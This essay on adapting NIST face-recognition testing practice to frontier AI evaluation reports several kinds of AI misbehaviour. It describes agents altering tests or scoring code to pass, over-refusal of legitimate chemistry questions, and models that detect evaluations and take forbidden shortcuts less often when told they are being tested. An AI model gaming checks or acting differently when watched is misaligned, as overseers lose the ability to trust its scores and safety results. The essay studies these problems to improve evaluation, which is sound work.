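CAISI names the models in its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which is from the Chinese company Z.ai. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, it used Z.ai's own figures alongside its tests. Both models have downloadable weights, but the developer of a hosted model would have to agree before the test that the results would be published whatever they showed, as face recognition developers do in NIST's tests.

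A frontier developer has more to lose from such an agreement than a face recognition startup, and it can refuse. A table showing which model gives the best help with chemical weapons would also be a security risk, because it would help people who want to make them. The tester could reduce this risk by publishing only whether each model met a stated limit. Naming companies should work better in one respect than it does in face recognition. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so buyers would notice a missing name and hold it against the company.

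The US government withheld key documents on its AI testing framework despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Testing the version people use

A weakness of the face tests is that NIST accepts prototypes that customers cannot buy. Testing a hosted AI model through the service that customers use avoids this problem, but that service includes more than the model.

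Claude Fable 5 shows the difficulty of deciding what to test. Its safeguards flagged some test questions as dangerous. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers who used the developer interface got a refusal, and had to either count it as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Some tried to measure Fable 5 alone, and others measured what a customer would get. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, recorded a switch to the older model on about 8% of tasks.

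Counting refusals as failures can change a model's score by more than the gap between rival models. If a model solves 70% of tasks without safeguards, and its safeguards block 8% of tasks at random, its score falls to about 64% when refusals count as failures. Customers need the lower figure, while people worried about a stolen model, or about what a model does inside the company, need the higher one. Outsiders couldn't independently test the version without safeguards, because Anthropic had not released Claude Mythos 5 to the public.

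A hosted model can also change without notice, whereas a face algorithm has a version number and stays the same. Testers of a hosted model would therefore have to rerun some questions regularly and require the developer to announce changes.

### Money from outside

Congress pays for NIST's face tests, and Raji and colleagues give good reasons to want something similar for AI. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the companies they inspected. The trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their work, so the change in who paid them may not explain all of the improvement. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. This is a reason to rotate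 the evaluators who now work inside AI companies, though some of their knowledge of the company would be lost.

A fund for frontier AI would have to pay for computing as well as staff, because every test of a hosted model costs money. Testers who work without a company's invitation would also need protection. Clearview subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinized it, and Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers studying its advertising.

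Public money does not guarantee neutrality, though. NIST's Commerce Department overseers presented its first DeepSeek evaluation as a victory, and CAISI's mandate includes ensuring American dominance of international standards. In face recognition, NIST has no obvious favorite and tests Chinese companies by the same procedure as American ones. An AI center with a mission to promote American AI would need visible safeguards, such as fixing the list of tests in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or getting funding from several governments.

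### Error rates for each use

NIST's practice of separating results by type of picture, and of fixing one error rate while reporting the other, would improve AI safety tests. A model can avoid helping poisoners by refusing every chemistry question, but then it also fails to help chemistry students. Testers could therefore report how often models answer harmful requests when each model wrongly refuses the same share of legitimate ones. FedScoop reports that models tested with DualChem often recognized that a question could serve harmful ends and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when risk was high and benefit low, but found no such pattern.

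Customers can set the threshold of a face matcher, but a hosted model usually has no such setting. The tester would have to ask the developer for versions with stricter and looser safeguards, or report results only at the product's one operating point.

Frontier models also have too many uses to list. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework would have each organization design its own set of tests for its intended use (summarized in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)). That suits a hospital or a bank, but it won't produce a public table that compares systems on the same test.

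CAISI went the opposite way and combined its nine tests into one scale. It borrowed a method from school examinations in which model i solves task j with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. On the resulting scale, every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, Claude Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The formula assumes that each model has a single ability. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and lost to it by 17 points on abstract reasoning, so a buyer who wants a model for mathematics would learn the wrong thing from the scale.

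### What a face test never has to deal with

Apart from labeling mistakes, everyone agrees on whether two photographs show the same person. Many of the questions about frontier models have no agreed right answer. In DualChem, the models' ratings of how dangerous a question was differed considerably from the experts', and experts can disagree among themselves. The most important quantity is uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. Measuring it directly takes an experiment comparing people who use the model with people who don't. CAISSI has published draft advice on evaluating uplift and, according to NIST, is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

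A face recognition developer also packages its software with the settings it considers best, and NIST calls a few fixed functions. The tester of an AI model, however, writes the prompt, chooses the tools and sets the budget. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of these choices. To check that it had set up DeepSeek's model properly, CAISI first reproduced one of the developer's own results. Without such a check, a low score may show only that the tester didn't know how to use the model, which is a serious problem when the test is supposed to rule out a dangerous ability. AI developers could supply the setup themselves, as face recognition developers do, but then they could tune it to the test.

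An AI agent that can write and run code may also cheat in ways that a face matcher can't, by finding a way to score well without doing the task. NIST cites researchers at METR who saw models change the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. So testers have to read the records of what the agent did, or have software read them.

The hardest difference to overcome is the number of trials needed. If an agent does something disastrous in one of every 100,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of finding nothing. By the rule of three, ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence takes 300,000 runs without a disaster. Face testers can reach numbers like that by comparing each person's photo with everyone else's, but agent runs can't be paired this way. At $2 each, 300,000 runs would cost $600,000, and long tasks would cost far more.

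An average can hide a failure that is common in one scenario. If an agent never cheats in 24 scenarios and cheats half the time in the 25th, its average is 2%. The Department of Homeland Security avoided this problem in its liveness tests by publishing the error rate for the worst type of attack, and AI testers could do the same for the worst scenario. This would still miss failures in scenarios that nobody thought to include.

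### Models that recognize a test

Raji and colleagues mention a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. Frontier models pose a similar problem because a language model can detect on its own that a situation looks like a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. A face algorithm processes a test image like any other unless its developer has programmed it to cheat.

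*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to come from a benchmark. The record's score was the share of answers pointing to a test. Each model's result was how often a randomly chosen test record scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.0. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three American companies' families.

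In 2025 Needham and colleagues reported up to 0.83 with a similar method, and up to 0.95 on agent tasks. The two studies used different records, so comparing the figures doesn't measure progress. Because the method uses direct questions, it shows what a model can recognize but not whether the model would think about the matter unprompted. It also relies on honest answers. The questions that worked best for one model sometimes did little better than chance with another.

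Chinese models can also recognize when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that they had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. One of them was DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model CAISI tested, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that refused to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested.

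It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in comparable real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to respond properly. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often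 guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

A small experiment published a week later points to a larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may be consistent with OpenAI's. If the effect is general, Fable 5.2's cheating rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's public tracker could understate how often it cheats in real use.

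Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in its own models by examining their internal workings as well as their words. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behavior changed, or in which direction, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

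### Proposed remedies

Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores next to safety results, which would at least warn readers. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues went further. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted as it did with real users. But this worked on a model they had altered themselves, and outside testers rarely get access to a frontier model's internals.

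*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of particular tests and monitoring methods from models' training text. Cam admits that the case rests mostly on intuition. Filtering would make it harder for a model to identify a known benchmark, but it wouldn't stop a capable model from noticing that a scenario is implausible.

CAISI is also working on how to run rigorous tests even when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. That is the aim of a research agreement it signed in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data that the owner won't share (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). OpenMined's main program, PySyft, lets a researcher analyze a dataset without seeing or copying it (ExecutiveGov, *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined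 to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*).

Testing a hosted model involves two secrets, the test questions and the model's weights. Running the test on the developer's computers may reveal the questions to the developer, while running it on the tester's computers gives the tester the weights, which may be worth billions. Protecting both requires a machine that neither side can inspect or a third party that both trust. Even then, the tester must limit the number of attempts, and someone must confirm that the tested model is the one customers use.

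This kind of software could also help with models that recognize when they are being tested. The best way to check a safety test is to compare it with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but only the developer holds the records of real conversations, and users would object if it handed them over. With a method like PySyft, an outside evaluator could run its analysis on those records and receive only the error rates. So far, the agreement with OpenMined covers research, and no government is publicly known to have tested a frontier model this way.
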